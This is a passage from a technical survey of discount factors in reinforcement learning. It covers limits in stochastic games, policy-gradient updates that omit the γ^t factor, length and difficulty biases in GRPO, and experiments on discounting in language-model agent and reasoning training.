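Blackwell's argument also applies to finite games of perfect information, in which both players see the state and only one of them chooses an action in each state. At each γ, both players have optimal strategies that always take the same action in the same state. There are finitely many pairs of such strategies, and the return from each pair is again a ratio of polynomials in γ. One pair is therefore optimal at every γ close enough to one, and both limits hold.

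If the players move simultaneously, the policy limit can fail even with finitely many states and actions. Renault discusses the "Big Match", which Gillette introduced in 1957. In each round, player 1 picks top or bottom while player 2 picks left or right. Bottom continues the game, with a payoff of 0 against left and 1 against right. Top ends the game and fixes the payoff forever, at 1 against left and 0 against right.

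The value is 1/2 at every γ, so the value limit holds trivially. Player 1's optimal discounted strategy picks top with probability (1−γ)/(2−γ), about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. If player 2 always picks right, player 1 eventually picks top and earns 0 forever after. Raising γ postpones this but does not prevent it, so every discounted optimum guarantees a long-run average of only 0, although 1/2 is available. In the limit player 1 never picks top, and player 2 can hold the payoff to 0 by always picking left. This is worse than the stopping problem, where each discounted optimum was at least a good policy.

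Player 1 can do better by remembering what player 2 has done. Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 how to guarantee nearly 1/2 by picking top less often when player 2 has mostly picked right, and more often when player 2 has mostly picked left. Mertens and Neyman later proved that every finite game has such robust strategies for both players. In their construction, a player keeps adjusting an artificial discount factor, becoming more patient after good payoffs and less patient after poor ones.

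In finite games with visible states, the value always converges as γ approaches 1. Bewley and Kohlberg proved this in 1976 by showing that, near γ = 1, the value is a power series in some fractional power of 1−γ, which cannot oscillate forever. *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value* (Vigeral, 2013) shows that having finitely many states does not guarantee convergence. Its game has four states, and each player chooses a number from an interval. Payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the choices, but the probabilities oscillate infinitely often as the choices approach zero. The optimal choices approach zero as γ approaches 1, so the value oscillates too. Averaging payoffs over a fixed number of steps instead of discounting them does not restore convergence. Vigeral notes that in some games of this type, player 1 can guarantee 1 when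 the game lasts 100 or 10,000 steps, while player 2 can force −1 when it lasts 1,000 or 100,000.

*Zero-sum repeated games* (Ziliotto, 2013) gives a counterexample with seven states and two actions per player. The players take turns controlling the game and observe every action and payoff, but they see only a shared signal about the state. Their common belief about the state can take infinitely many values, so with this belief as the state variable, the state space is again infinite.

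Player 1 wants to leave a group of states that gives a reward of 0, and player 2 wants to leave a group that gives a reward of 1. Leaving carries a risk of getting stuck forever in the state the player likes least. Waiting reduces the risk, but cutting it to 1/2ⁿ takes about 2ⁿ steps. The best compromise is a risk of about √(2(1−γ)). Player 1 can set its risk to any power of 1/2, while player 2 can use only the even powers. When the ideal risk is an even power, the players are evenly matched. When it is an odd power, player 2 must accept a risk twice or half the ideal, which increases the combined loss from waiting and risk by a quarter.

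The value therefore approaches 1/2 along effective horizons of 512, 8,192 and so on, and 5/9 along horizons of 2,048, 32,768 and so on. The optimal waits also grow without limit, so the strategies converge to never leaving, and both limits fail. Hidden states alone do not cause this, because a single agent with finitely many hidden states, actions and signals always has a well-defined long-run value, according to a proof by Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille that Renault cites. Ziliotto constructs a related two-player game in which the value of the T-step average does not converge either, so the discounted value has no long-run value to approach.

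## Update rules that do not follow the stated objective

The guarantees so far assume that the algorithm maximizes the discounted return. Many popular algorithms don't, because their update rules leave out one of the discount factors in their stated objective. The resulting update may not be in the best direction for either the discounted return or the total reward, and in some problems it lowers both.

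### Where the discount factor belongs

Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, in small steps. Each step should go in the direction that raises the objective fastest, which is the gradient. For the discounted return from a fixed distribution of starting states, the policy gradient theorem of Sutton and colleagues (1999) gives

$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

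Q_γ(s,a) is the discounted return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The last factor is the parameter change that makes the chosen action more likely.

Discounting enters this formula twice. Q_γ discounts later rewards back to time t, when the agent acts. The factor γ^t then discounts that value back to the start, because the objective is the return from the start. At γ = 0.99, an action at step 300 that adds 1 to the return from that step adds only 0.049 to the objective.

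Most implementations keep the discount inside Q_γ and drop the factor γ^t:

$$U(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2020) checked the eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular code library, and found that all of them use U. Only one of the eight papers that introduced these algorithms points out the difference, and three make false statements about it.

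Researchers drop the factor for a practical reason. In many simulated robot-control tasks, they train with γ = 0.99 but want a high total reward over 1,000 steps, as Tang, Rowland and colleagues note in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (2021). With γ^t included, an action at step 500 would have less than 1 per cent of the weight of an action at step 0, and the agent would learn almost nothing from the second half of an episode. Keeping the factor and raising γ to 0.999 would suit the task better, but Tang and colleagues report that this rarely works well, perhaps because the estimates become noisier.

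Without γ^t, late states count as much as early ones. *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) shows the effect with an agent that moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 regardless of its actions. Its reward at each step is minus the squared difference between its action and its position, and its policy is centered on the same action in every state. The best center is about 0.5 without discounting, about 0.45 at γ = 0.995, and about 0.01 at γ = 0.5, where almost all the weight is on the first few steps. Algorithms that included γ^t found the lower values, while those that omitted it stayed near 0.5 at every γ.

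A designer who wanted the most total reward would prefer the incorrect update here, because it ignores a discount the designer never wanted. This works because the agent's actions don't affect which states it visits.

### A direction that is not a gradient

When actions do affect the states, U is in general not the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas prove this with a two-decision problem. The agent enters a second state with probability p, and otherwise the episode ends. In the second state it earns 1 with probability q. The expected total reward is pq, and the expected discounted return is γpq. If the parameters are p and q, the three directions are as follows.

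| Direction | Component for p | Component for q |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of total reward | q | p |
| Gradient of discounted return | γq | γp |
| Usual update, U | γq | p |

The usual update treats the first decision as if the objective were discounted and the second as if it were not. No function has these slopes. If one did, its value would return to where it began after any closed loop. From p = q = 0, raising p to 1 changes the supposed function by 0, since q is 0. Raising q to 1 then adds 1, lowering p to 0 subtracts γ, and lowering q to 0 changes nothing. Both parameters are back at 0, but the function has risen by 1−γ.

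Nota and Thomas make the same point with second derivatives. For a smooth function, differentiating with respect to p and then q gives the same result as the reverse order. Here the two results are γ and 1, which agree only when γ = 1.

The update U is a weighted sum over states of ∇V_γ(s), with weights that depend on how often the agent visits each state. The problem arises because U accounts for how the parameters change the value of each state, but not for how they change the frequency of visits.

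An update can be useful without being a gradient, so Nota and Thomas also ask whether it ends at a reasonable policy. They construct a problem in which it ends at the worst policy. In a simplified version, the agent faces two situations and chooses between actions A and B in each. It cannot tell the situations apart, so it picks A with the same probability p in both.

- In the first situation, A earns 1 and B earns 0. Either way, the second situation follows.
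- In the second, B earns 2 and ends the episode. A earns nothing immediately but leads to a reward of 100 a few steps later.

When γ = 0, only immediate rewards count. The discounted return from the start is p and the total reward is 2 + 99p, so both are highest when the agent always picks A. The usual update adds up A's immediate advantage in the two situations, which is +1 in the first and −2 in the second. The sum is −1 at every p, so the agent learns to always pick B, which gives the lowest possible discounted return and total reward. If the update included the factor γ^t, the second situation would have no weight, and the agent would learn to pick A.

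Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity. In the version above, the same failure occurs at γ = 0.99 if 100 steps separate the two choices and the reward of 100 comes 1,000 steps after the second.

The failure also depends on the two situations sharing a parameter. If each situation had its own probability, the agent would pick A in the first and B in the second, which is the best policy for the discounted return. Nota and Thomas argue that such sharing is common because it happens whenever the agent sees only part of the state or a neural network represents the policy.

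### Kakade's exact gradient

Kakade had shown in 2001 that a closely related direction is the exact gradient of a discounted problem, which seems to contradict this proof. A lemma by Thomas shows how both results can hold. In a continuing task, let d_π be the long-run distribution of states under the current policy. The usual update, averaged over the states the agent visits, is

$$U=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q_\gamma(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\nabla V_\gamma(s).$$

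Apart from the constant 1−γ, the right-hand side is the gradient of the discounted return for an agent that starts in a state drawn from d_π, if we hold d_π fixed when differentiating. Omitting γ^t in that problem changes only the size of the update, because d_π stays the same over time and γ^t would always multiply the same average.

But d_π depends on the current policy, so when the policy changes, the next update follows the gradient of a different discounted problem. Each update goes uphill on the problem defined by the current policy, but the updates as a whole do not follow the gradient of any single function.

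If we differentiate d_π as well, we get the gradient of the gain, because the discounted return averaged over d_π is the gain divided by 1−γ:

$$\nabla g=U+(1-\gamma)\sum_s V_\gamma(s)\,\nabla d_\pi(s).$$

The last term is the error in the usual update when it is used to raise average reward. V_γ contains the large constant g/(1−γ), but this cancels because probabilities always add up to one. The remainder is close to (1−γ) times a sum involving the relative values, so the error vanishes as γ approaches one.

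A lower discount factor can change which policy the algorithm learns. The paper that introduced SAC, one of the eight algorithms in the survey, states that methods of this kind optimize average reward, but they do not in the two-loop problem at γ = 0.8. Going left has the higher discounted return whatever the agent's current policy, so the update keeps making that choice more likely, even though going right has the higher average reward.

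### How large the error is

For episodic tasks, Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, compares the usual update with the gradient of the total reward J and finds the difference exactly:

$$U=\nabla J-(1-\gamma)\sum_s V_\gamma(s)\,\nabla\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\Pr(s_t=s)\Big].$$

The bracket is the expected number of visits to s after the start. In the two-decision problem, the agent reaches the second state with probability p, and that state has value q. The error is therefore (1−γ)q in the first component and 0 in the second, as in the table. In the worst-policy example at γ = 0, the true gradient is 99 and the error is 100, which leaves −1.

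Nota proves that the error is at most a constant times 1−γ. The constant grows with the number of states and the largest possible total reward, so in a large problem the bound may guarantee little at γ = 0.99. But the bound also implies that raising γ toward 1 over time removes the error. Gradient methods still converge if their errors shrink at least in proportion to the step size. For example, if the step size at update i is 1/i, γ can be set to 1−1/i, which is 0.99 at update 100 and 0.9999 at update 10,000.

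Under this schedule the gradient of the total reward tends to zero. In the conclusion, Nota calls this convergence to the optimal policy, but a zero gradient guarantees only a stationary point, which need not be the best policy. The proof also requires a smoothness condition that, as Nota acknowledges, standard neural networks rarely satisfy. It analyses the exact average update, but in practice that average has to be estimated, and a higher γ makes the estimates noisier.

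*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual update with the gradient of the discounted return. It first studies policies with separate parameters for every state. If every state can be a starting state, and every policy either is certain to end the episode or keeps mixing through all the states, the usual update brings the discounted return to its optimum despite the missing factor. With separate parameters, the best choice in one state never conflicts with the best choice in another, so the weights on the states affect only how fast the agent learns in each. *Understanding Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Wu, Shi and colleagues) offers a similar explanation for the success of the usual update. If some policy is best from every starting state and the agent can represent it, that policy remains best when the distribution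 of starting states changes.

Omitting the factor can even speed up learning. Wang and colleagues calculate the usual update's remaining error late in training, divided by that of the update that keeps the factor, for equal step sizes and a single best action in each state. This ratio equals the average over states of each state's share of discounted visits under the best policy divided by its share of undiscounted visits. The usual update has the smaller error when the ratio is below 1. For example, if two states have undiscounted shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is 0.81 when their discounted shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.56 when they are both 0.5. The usual update does better in the first case because it gives more weight to the second state, which slows learning because it is visited less under either method.

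This guarantee of reaching the optimum no longer applies with shared parameters. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between the two directions, after rescaling, shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ. They also trained small neural networks on two grid-world tasks and a swinging-arm task, with ten random seeds each. The corrected and uncorrected versions became more alike as γ rose. At lower values of γ, the uncorrected version often learned faster, though the corrected version improved faster at first in some settings of one grid world.

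Raising γ therefore brings the usual update closer to both gradients. At a moderate γ, Wang and colleagues' guarantee still holds only for the surrogate objective, not the original one.

### Putting the factor back

The simplest correction is to multiply each update by γ^t. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2022) in which PPO, the most popular of these algorithms, did better on some tasks without this correction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that late steps help the network learn a useful representation of states, even if the discounted objective gives those steps little weight.

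*Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (Che, Vasan and Mahmood, 2023) reduces this waste by averaging the weights from all visits to the same state. Suppose the agent visits a state at steps 0 and 300, with γ = 0.99. The simple correction gives the first visit a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.049. Averaging gives both visits a weight of about 0.52. Che and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, these averages converge to the ratio of discounted to undiscounted visits, the factor needed to recover the true gradient. Averaging also makes the estimate less noisy. In large problems, where exact repeats are rare, a separate neural network learns to predict the weight from the state.

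In a two-state problem where the uncorrected update learned the wrong action, the corrected update learned the right one. It also performed as well as or better than the uncorrected version on several standard control tasks. But no correction of this kind can help when the states that occur late in an episode never occur early, because, as Thomas points out, the discounted objective then requires the algorithm to ignore late data. If the discount is artificial, a perfect correction makes the algorithm optimize the wrong objective more closely.

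Tang and colleagues aim at the original objective instead. They estimate returns at a high discount factor γ′ from returns at a lower one, γ. Write P for the transition probabilities under the current policy. Then

$$V_{\gamma'}=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\Big[(\gamma'-\gamma)(I-\gamma P)^{-1}P\Big]^k V_\gamma .$$

Keeping only the first term gives V_γ. The second term adds a fraction of V_γ at a state a random number of steps later, which restores some of the reward beyond the original horizon. Each further term uses a state another random number of steps later. If the sum stops at k = K, the error is at most ((γ′−γ)/(1−γ))^(K+1) times the largest possible return at γ′. For γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.999, the ratio (γ′−γ)/(1−γ) is 0.9, so reducing this bound to 1 per cent takes 44 terms.

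Each term also adds noise. As Tang and colleagues added terms in a ten-state test that went from γ = 0.2 to 0.8, the error of exact calculations kept falling, but the error of estimates from ten sampled trajectories fell and then rose slightly. They also apply the expansion to the usual policy update, which gives a family of updates between a short horizon and a long one.

### Length and difficulty in language-model training

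Training language models to reason often uses no discount, but the update can still depart from the objective. The model answers a question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a checking program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The original objective is the average reward over questions, which equals accuracy.

A popular algorithm for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. For each question q, it samples a group of G answers. Answer i has L_i tokens, written o_{i,1}, o_{i,2} and so on, and reward R_i. Leaving aside a rule that limits the size of each update, GRPO moves the parameters in the direction

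$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\cdot\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}),$$

where R̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. The policy gradient theorem calls for R_i − R̄ but for neither of the divisions, as Liu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025).

If a group contains two answers, a correct one of 100 tokens and a wrong one of 400, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

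| Answer | Reward minus average | Divided by σ | GRPO weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.5 | −1 | −0.0025 |

Suppose the model has already made a mistake that guarantees a wrong answer, and it can either stop at 100 tokens or ramble on to 400. The reward is 0 either way, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. But GRPO gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the 100-token answer and −0.0025 in the 400-token answer. Because it penalizes each token of the shorter answer four times as heavily, it teaches the model to ramble. When the answer is certain to be correct, the effect reverses and GRPO favors brevity.

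The division by length also recreates the defect that Nota and Thomas found. Subtracting an average reward normally has no effect on the expected update, but this is no longer true when each answer has a different divisor. Let c be the probability of a correct answer. With many samples, and with division by length alone, the update for a question is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[R/L\big]-c\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[1/L\big].$$

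The second term multiplies a gradient by c, which also depends on the parameters. If the model can change its accuracy and its answer lengths separately, the mixed second derivatives would be unequal, so no function has this direction as its gradient.

Dividing by σ has a milder effect. With many samples σ is √(c(1−c)), and

$$\frac{\nabla c}{\sqrt{c(1-c)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{c}\,\big).$$

Without the length division, GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √c, where c is the model's accuracy on a question, rather than the average of c. This surrogate gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. Raising one question's accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.20 to 2 arcsin √c, while raising another's from 1 to 6 per cent adds 0.29. If the model could make only one of these improvements, maximizing the surrogate would mean making the second, although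 the first adds twice as much accuracy. A model that answers every question correctly maximizes both averages.

Liu and colleagues remove both divisions and call the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing even when the reward was barely improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on five test sets much shorter, while maintaining accuracy. Researchers had often taken growing answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason at length. The experiment suggests that the length division causes part of the growth, but not all of it, since answers also grew without it.

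Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although PPO's published formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length, so dividing by length changes only the scale.

Later work supports the diagnosis but limits what it explains. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes the length bias to the same even split of credit across tokens, and also finds the bias in a simpler fine-tuning method. With that method, training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on correct answers with training on incorrect ones, and finds the same performance trends with the corrected algorithm as with standard GRPO. By November 2026, the practical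 guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommended Dr. GRPO to engineers whose models' answers grow longer without becoming more accurate.

The case against dividing by σ is weaker. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulates 6,000 questions whose starting difficulty comes from a real mathematics dataset. Each question has a single parameter that sets the probability of a correct answer. GRPO updates this parameter in proportion to σ, and Dr. GRPO updates it in proportion to σ². The parameter for a question with 1 per cent accuracy therefore changes about a fifth as fast as for one with 50 per cent under GRPO, but only a twenty-fifth as fast under Dr. GRPO. GRPO still makes the largest updates on questions of middling difficulty, but by a smaller margin than Dr. GRPO. In 150 steps, GRPO raised average accuracy on the hardest quarter of the questions to 99 per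 cent.

In this simulation, improving on one question never makes performance on another worse, so the weights affect only the speed of learning, as in the table-based policies of Wang and colleagues. A real language model uses the same parameters for every question, so the extra weight on hard questions can make it worse at others.

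## What trained agents do under different discounts

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, which removes the discount, and that researchers rarely explore other values. An answer ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit, so its total reward is finite even without a discount. Undiscounted updates also converge, because with a limit of H steps, working backwards from the last step gives exact values after H rounds.

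Many training setups give a single reward at the end, so any γ below 1 makes a longer answer worth less. Yang and colleagues suggest that discounting could be a simple way to control length.

The strength of this preference depends on what counts as a step. Suppose γ is 0.95 per turn, where a turn is one message or tool call. Ten extra turns multiply the final reward by 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so a short plan that succeeds 61 per cent of the time beats a plan that is certain to succeed but takes ten turns longer. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time gains from spending one more turn checking its work only if the check raises its success rate above 94.7 per cent. If the same 0.95 applied to every token, 100 extra tokens would reduce the reward to 0.6 per cent of its value.

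### An incentive to finish sooner

*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of training environments for language-model agents, many of which take several turns. GRPO compares the total rewards of whole attempts, so researchers who apply it to such tasks usually treat the entire interaction as one action. Liu, Sims and colleagues consider this a limitation because a single step leaves nothing to discount, which removes the incentive to solve problems quickly. Their method, a simple policy gradient that treats each response as an action, works with any γ.

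They tested the effect on a guessing game. The model has to find a number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it learns whether the number is higher or lower. As they lowered γ, a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to take fewer turns and approached what they give as the optimum for binary search, log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6. (Binary search in fact needs at most six guesses and 4.86 on average.)

An agent that counts up from 1 also finds the number every time, if the turn limit allows it. With a single reward of 1 for winning, counting and binary search are both worth 1 at γ = 1. At γ = 0.9, binary search is worth 0.67 and counting 0.20. Here the discount only breaks a tie between strategies that win equally often. Calling binary search optimal still assumes that extra guesses should lower the score, which does not follow from the win rate alone.

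Liu, Sims and colleagues note that researchers who use GRPO often get efficient behavior by tuning the maximum number of turns instead. A low limit can reduce the success rate when the extra turns would be useful. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained a small model on text-adventure tasks that take four steps to solve. It succeeded 55 per cent of the time with a limit of 6 steps and 88 per cent with a limit of 16. On real programming tasks, a larger model succeeded 3 per cent of the time with 10 tool calls and 22 per cent with 40, though the second setting also allowed twice as many tokens.

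The guide states the agent's objective as a discounted sum and includes γ in its PPO formulas, where it applies to each token. Its main experiments vary the environments, algorithms and rewards but not γ. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites both the guide and *GEM* as arguing that γ < 1 is incompatible with training methods that compare groups of attempts. *GEM* does describe such an incompatibility, but as a reason to replace GRPO, and it recommends being able to discount. The guide's main text doesn't argue against discounting.

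### A discount on every turn

Ma and colleagues ran a more direct test of γ. They trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which a user might ask the agent to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the other alarms. Executable checks determine whether the agent has succeeded. During training, ProCredit reruns these checks after every turn and gives the turn a reward equal to half the change in the fraction passed. Completing the whole task earns another reward of 1.

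The update gives each turn a credit with two parts. The first compares the attempt's undiscounted total score with the scores of other attempts at the same task. The second is the return from that turn onwards, discounted by γ. An attempt can last up to 50 turns.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 90 tasks, with three runs for each setting, and tested them on 168 other tasks. They also varied γ in GiGPO, a method that compares turns taken after the same checks have passed, and gave it the same progress rewards. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and the standard deviation across runs.

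| Method and model size | γ = 0.95 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ProCredit, 4B | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 71.5 ± 0.5 |
| ProCredit, 9B | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 78.2 ± 2.6 |
| ProCredit, 35B | 65.1 ± 7.4 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |
| GiGPO, 4B | 64.5 ± 3.8 | 64.7 ± 5.1 |
| GiGPO, 9B | 69.8 ± 2.2 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |
| GiGPO, 35B | 57.0 ± 3.3 | 74.4 ± 5.2 |

Removing the discount improved both ProCredit and GiGPO by more than 5 points at 9B and 35B. At these sizes, discounted ProCredit did worse than plain GRPO, which reached 72.8 per cent at 9B and 75.0 per cent at 35B without any progress rewards. The evidence is much weaker at 4B, where ProCredit gained 3 points, only slightly more than the spread among its discounted runs, and GiGPO did not gain. The experiment tested only two values of γ, so it cannot show whether a milder discount, such as 0.99, would have done any harm.

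With a discount, ProCredit's agents took 9 per cent fewer turns per attempt than GRPO's at 4B and 20 per cent fewer at 9B. Without a discount, their attempts were about as long as GRPO's. Ma and colleagues also sorted the test tasks by how often GRPO solved them.

| Model and tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
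| 4B, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9B, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

They conclude that the losses fall on medium and hard tasks, which need more turns, and that success on easy tasks hardly changes. That describes the 4B model well, but the 9B model's success rate also fell by 6.6 points on easy tasks, though it fell twice as much on medium tasks and roughly halved on hard ones.

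Ma and colleagues call the mechanism a "length tax". Inserting a turn that leaves the apps unchanged delays every later reward by one turn. Measured from any earlier turn, the discounted value of those rewards falls by a fraction 1−γ, or 5 per cent at γ = 0.95. Reading the list of alarms leaves the apps unchanged, so the tax applies whether or not the agent needs the list. A useful lookup can still raise the return, but only if it makes later rewards likely enough to outweigh the tax.

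### A discount on every token

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, reached a more favorable conclusion about discounting. They wanted models to answer mathematics questions correctly with less written reasoning, since every token takes computing time. They therefore valued shorter answers as well as correct ones, whereas AppWorld's completion rate does not depend on the number of turns.

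Their theory starts from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability of success, τ the step at which the answer ends, L the average of τ over successful answers, and H the longest answer allowed. With ε = 1−γ, the discounted return is

$$J_\gamma=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau-1}\mathbf{1}\{\text{success}\}\big]=p\,\big[1-\varepsilon(L-1)\big]+R,\qquad |R|\le\tfrac12(H-1)(H-2)\,\varepsilon^2 .$$

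As γ approaches one, policies are ranked first by their success probability p, and L only breaks ties. In any finite set of policies, a Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy and, among the most accurate policies, the shortest successful answers. Ayoub and colleagues infer that answers can get shorter, up to a point, without losing accuracy.

They illustrate the limits of this with three policies. The first succeeds 90 per cent of the time and ends at step 2. The second always succeeds, ending at step 3 or step 4 with equal probability. The third also always succeeds but ends at step 4 more often. The second beats the third at every γ between 0 and 1, so discounting breaks the tie between equally successful policies in favour of the faster one, as the theory describes. But the second policy's value, (γ² + γ³)/2, exceeds the first's, 0.9γ, only when γ is above about 0.93.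 Below that, the first policy is optimal under discounting even though it fails 10 per cent of the time.

The remainder R matters when applying the theory to real models because it grows with the square of the length limit. Ayoub and colleagues used a limit of 786 tokens on one dataset. At that limit, the bound on R falls below 0.01 only when the effective horizon exceeds about 5,500 tokens. At shorter horizons, the two-term formula may be a poor guide to which policy is best.

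The second is the assumption of finitely many policies. Ayoub and colleagues justify it for the deployed model, which always picks its most likely token, but training adjusts continuous parameters. Suppose a parameter x shortens a 200-token answer by 100x tokens and lowers its accuracy from 1 to 1−x². At γ = 0.999 the best x is about 0.05, which shortens the answer by five tokens and lowers accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point. Raising γ reduces this loss, but there is no threshold below γ = 1 at which it disappears, although it may become too small to notice.

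Ayoub and colleagues say the discount can be interpreted as a small penalty per token. The two differ when the answer is wrong, because discounting a reward of zero leaves it at zero however long the answer is. A penalty per token would instead encourage the model to give up sooner on questions it cannot solve.

### Shorter answers at the same accuracy

Ayoub and colleagues trained with GRPO and multiplied the reward for correctness by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens between the tags that mark the model's reasoning. They did not discount the reward for correct formatting. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

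They also added a penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model, because a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Shorter answers provide fewer tokens to train on, so where this mattered, they adjusted the number of answers sampled to make the token totals comparable.

The table shows their results on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder dataset. Each figure averages three training runs, with ten evaluations of each.

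| Dataset and model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |

Answers became 13 to 22 per cent shorter with almost no change in accuracy. Two larger models, trained on a different set of problems and tested on four competition and science benchmarks, also gave shorter answers. One of them, Phi-4, used 37 per cent fewer tokens on problems from the AMC 2023 competition. Its accuracy rose from 51 to 61 per cent on those problems but fell from 36.9 to 35.7 per cent on a set of olympiad problems. The averages for the larger models come from five evaluations of each model, so they are weak evidence of how much results would vary between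 training runs.

The close match in accuracy partly reflects how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They picked the run with the shortest answers from the discounted runs whose training accuracy equalled or exceeded that of the undiscounted run, so the tables exclude any run in which discounting reduced training accuracy. The results show that a suitable γ existed for these models and datasets and that the match held on the test questions, but not how a γ chosen in advance would perform.

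In a separate sweep, Ayoub and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K at a range of discount factors and found that lower ones reliably shortened answers but could also reduce accuracy. This fits their theory and makes their results compatible with those from AppWorld. Ma and colleagues used only GiGPO's default discount factor, 0.95 per turn, which reduces the final reward of a 34-turn task to 18 per cent of its value when seen from the first turn. Ayoub and colleagues instead tuned γ until it did no visible harm.

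Under GRPO, a discount close to one can do more than break ties. When every answer in a group is correct, the preference for brevity can be as strong under a mild discount as under a steep one. Suppose a group consists of two correct answers, one with 150 tokens of reasoning and the other with 250. At γ = 0.9999 their rewards are 0.985 and 0.975. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives +1 and −1, the same as at γ = 0.99.

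### A discount factor that is too high

In a much longer task, a low discount factor and a very high one were both harmful. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, trained agents to explore NetHack, a dungeon game that successful human players take 10,000 to 100,000 turns to finish. They rewarded the agents for revealing new parts of the map and ran PPO for 8 billion steps at each of several discount factors, with five random seeds.

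The returns rose steadily up to γ = 0.9995, an effective horizon of 2,000 steps, and collapsed at higher values. The rise would be expected if exploring well requires giving weight to distant rewards. The collapse is harder to explain by a change in the agent's objective, since a higher γ gives distant discoveries closer to their full weight. Matthews and colleagues think noisier return estimates are the likely cause. Their settings also leave returns unnormalized, so at a higher γ the network has to predict larger values with the same learning rate, which could add to the problem.

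Matthews and colleagues ran a second sweep on a hierarchical agent, in which a controller chooses how to weight several reward functions and a lower-level policy acts on that choice for up to 128 steps. They varied the controller's discount factor, γ, and kept the lower level's at 0.999. The controller's γ made little difference, and with a value near 0.99 the agent still did better than PPO at 0.9995. They conclude that the hierarchy helps through better exploration rather than longer-term planning. However, the agent as a whole was never short-sighted, because its lower level kept a horizon of 1,000 steps.

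### Telling preference from learning difficulty

Varying γ across training runs changes both which policy has the highest discounted return and how easily the algorithm can find that policy. A lower score may come from either change.

Samiei and colleagues solve the two-branch problem exactly by hand, which removes the second effect. Nothing has to be learned, so each switch in the best choice reflects only a change of preference.

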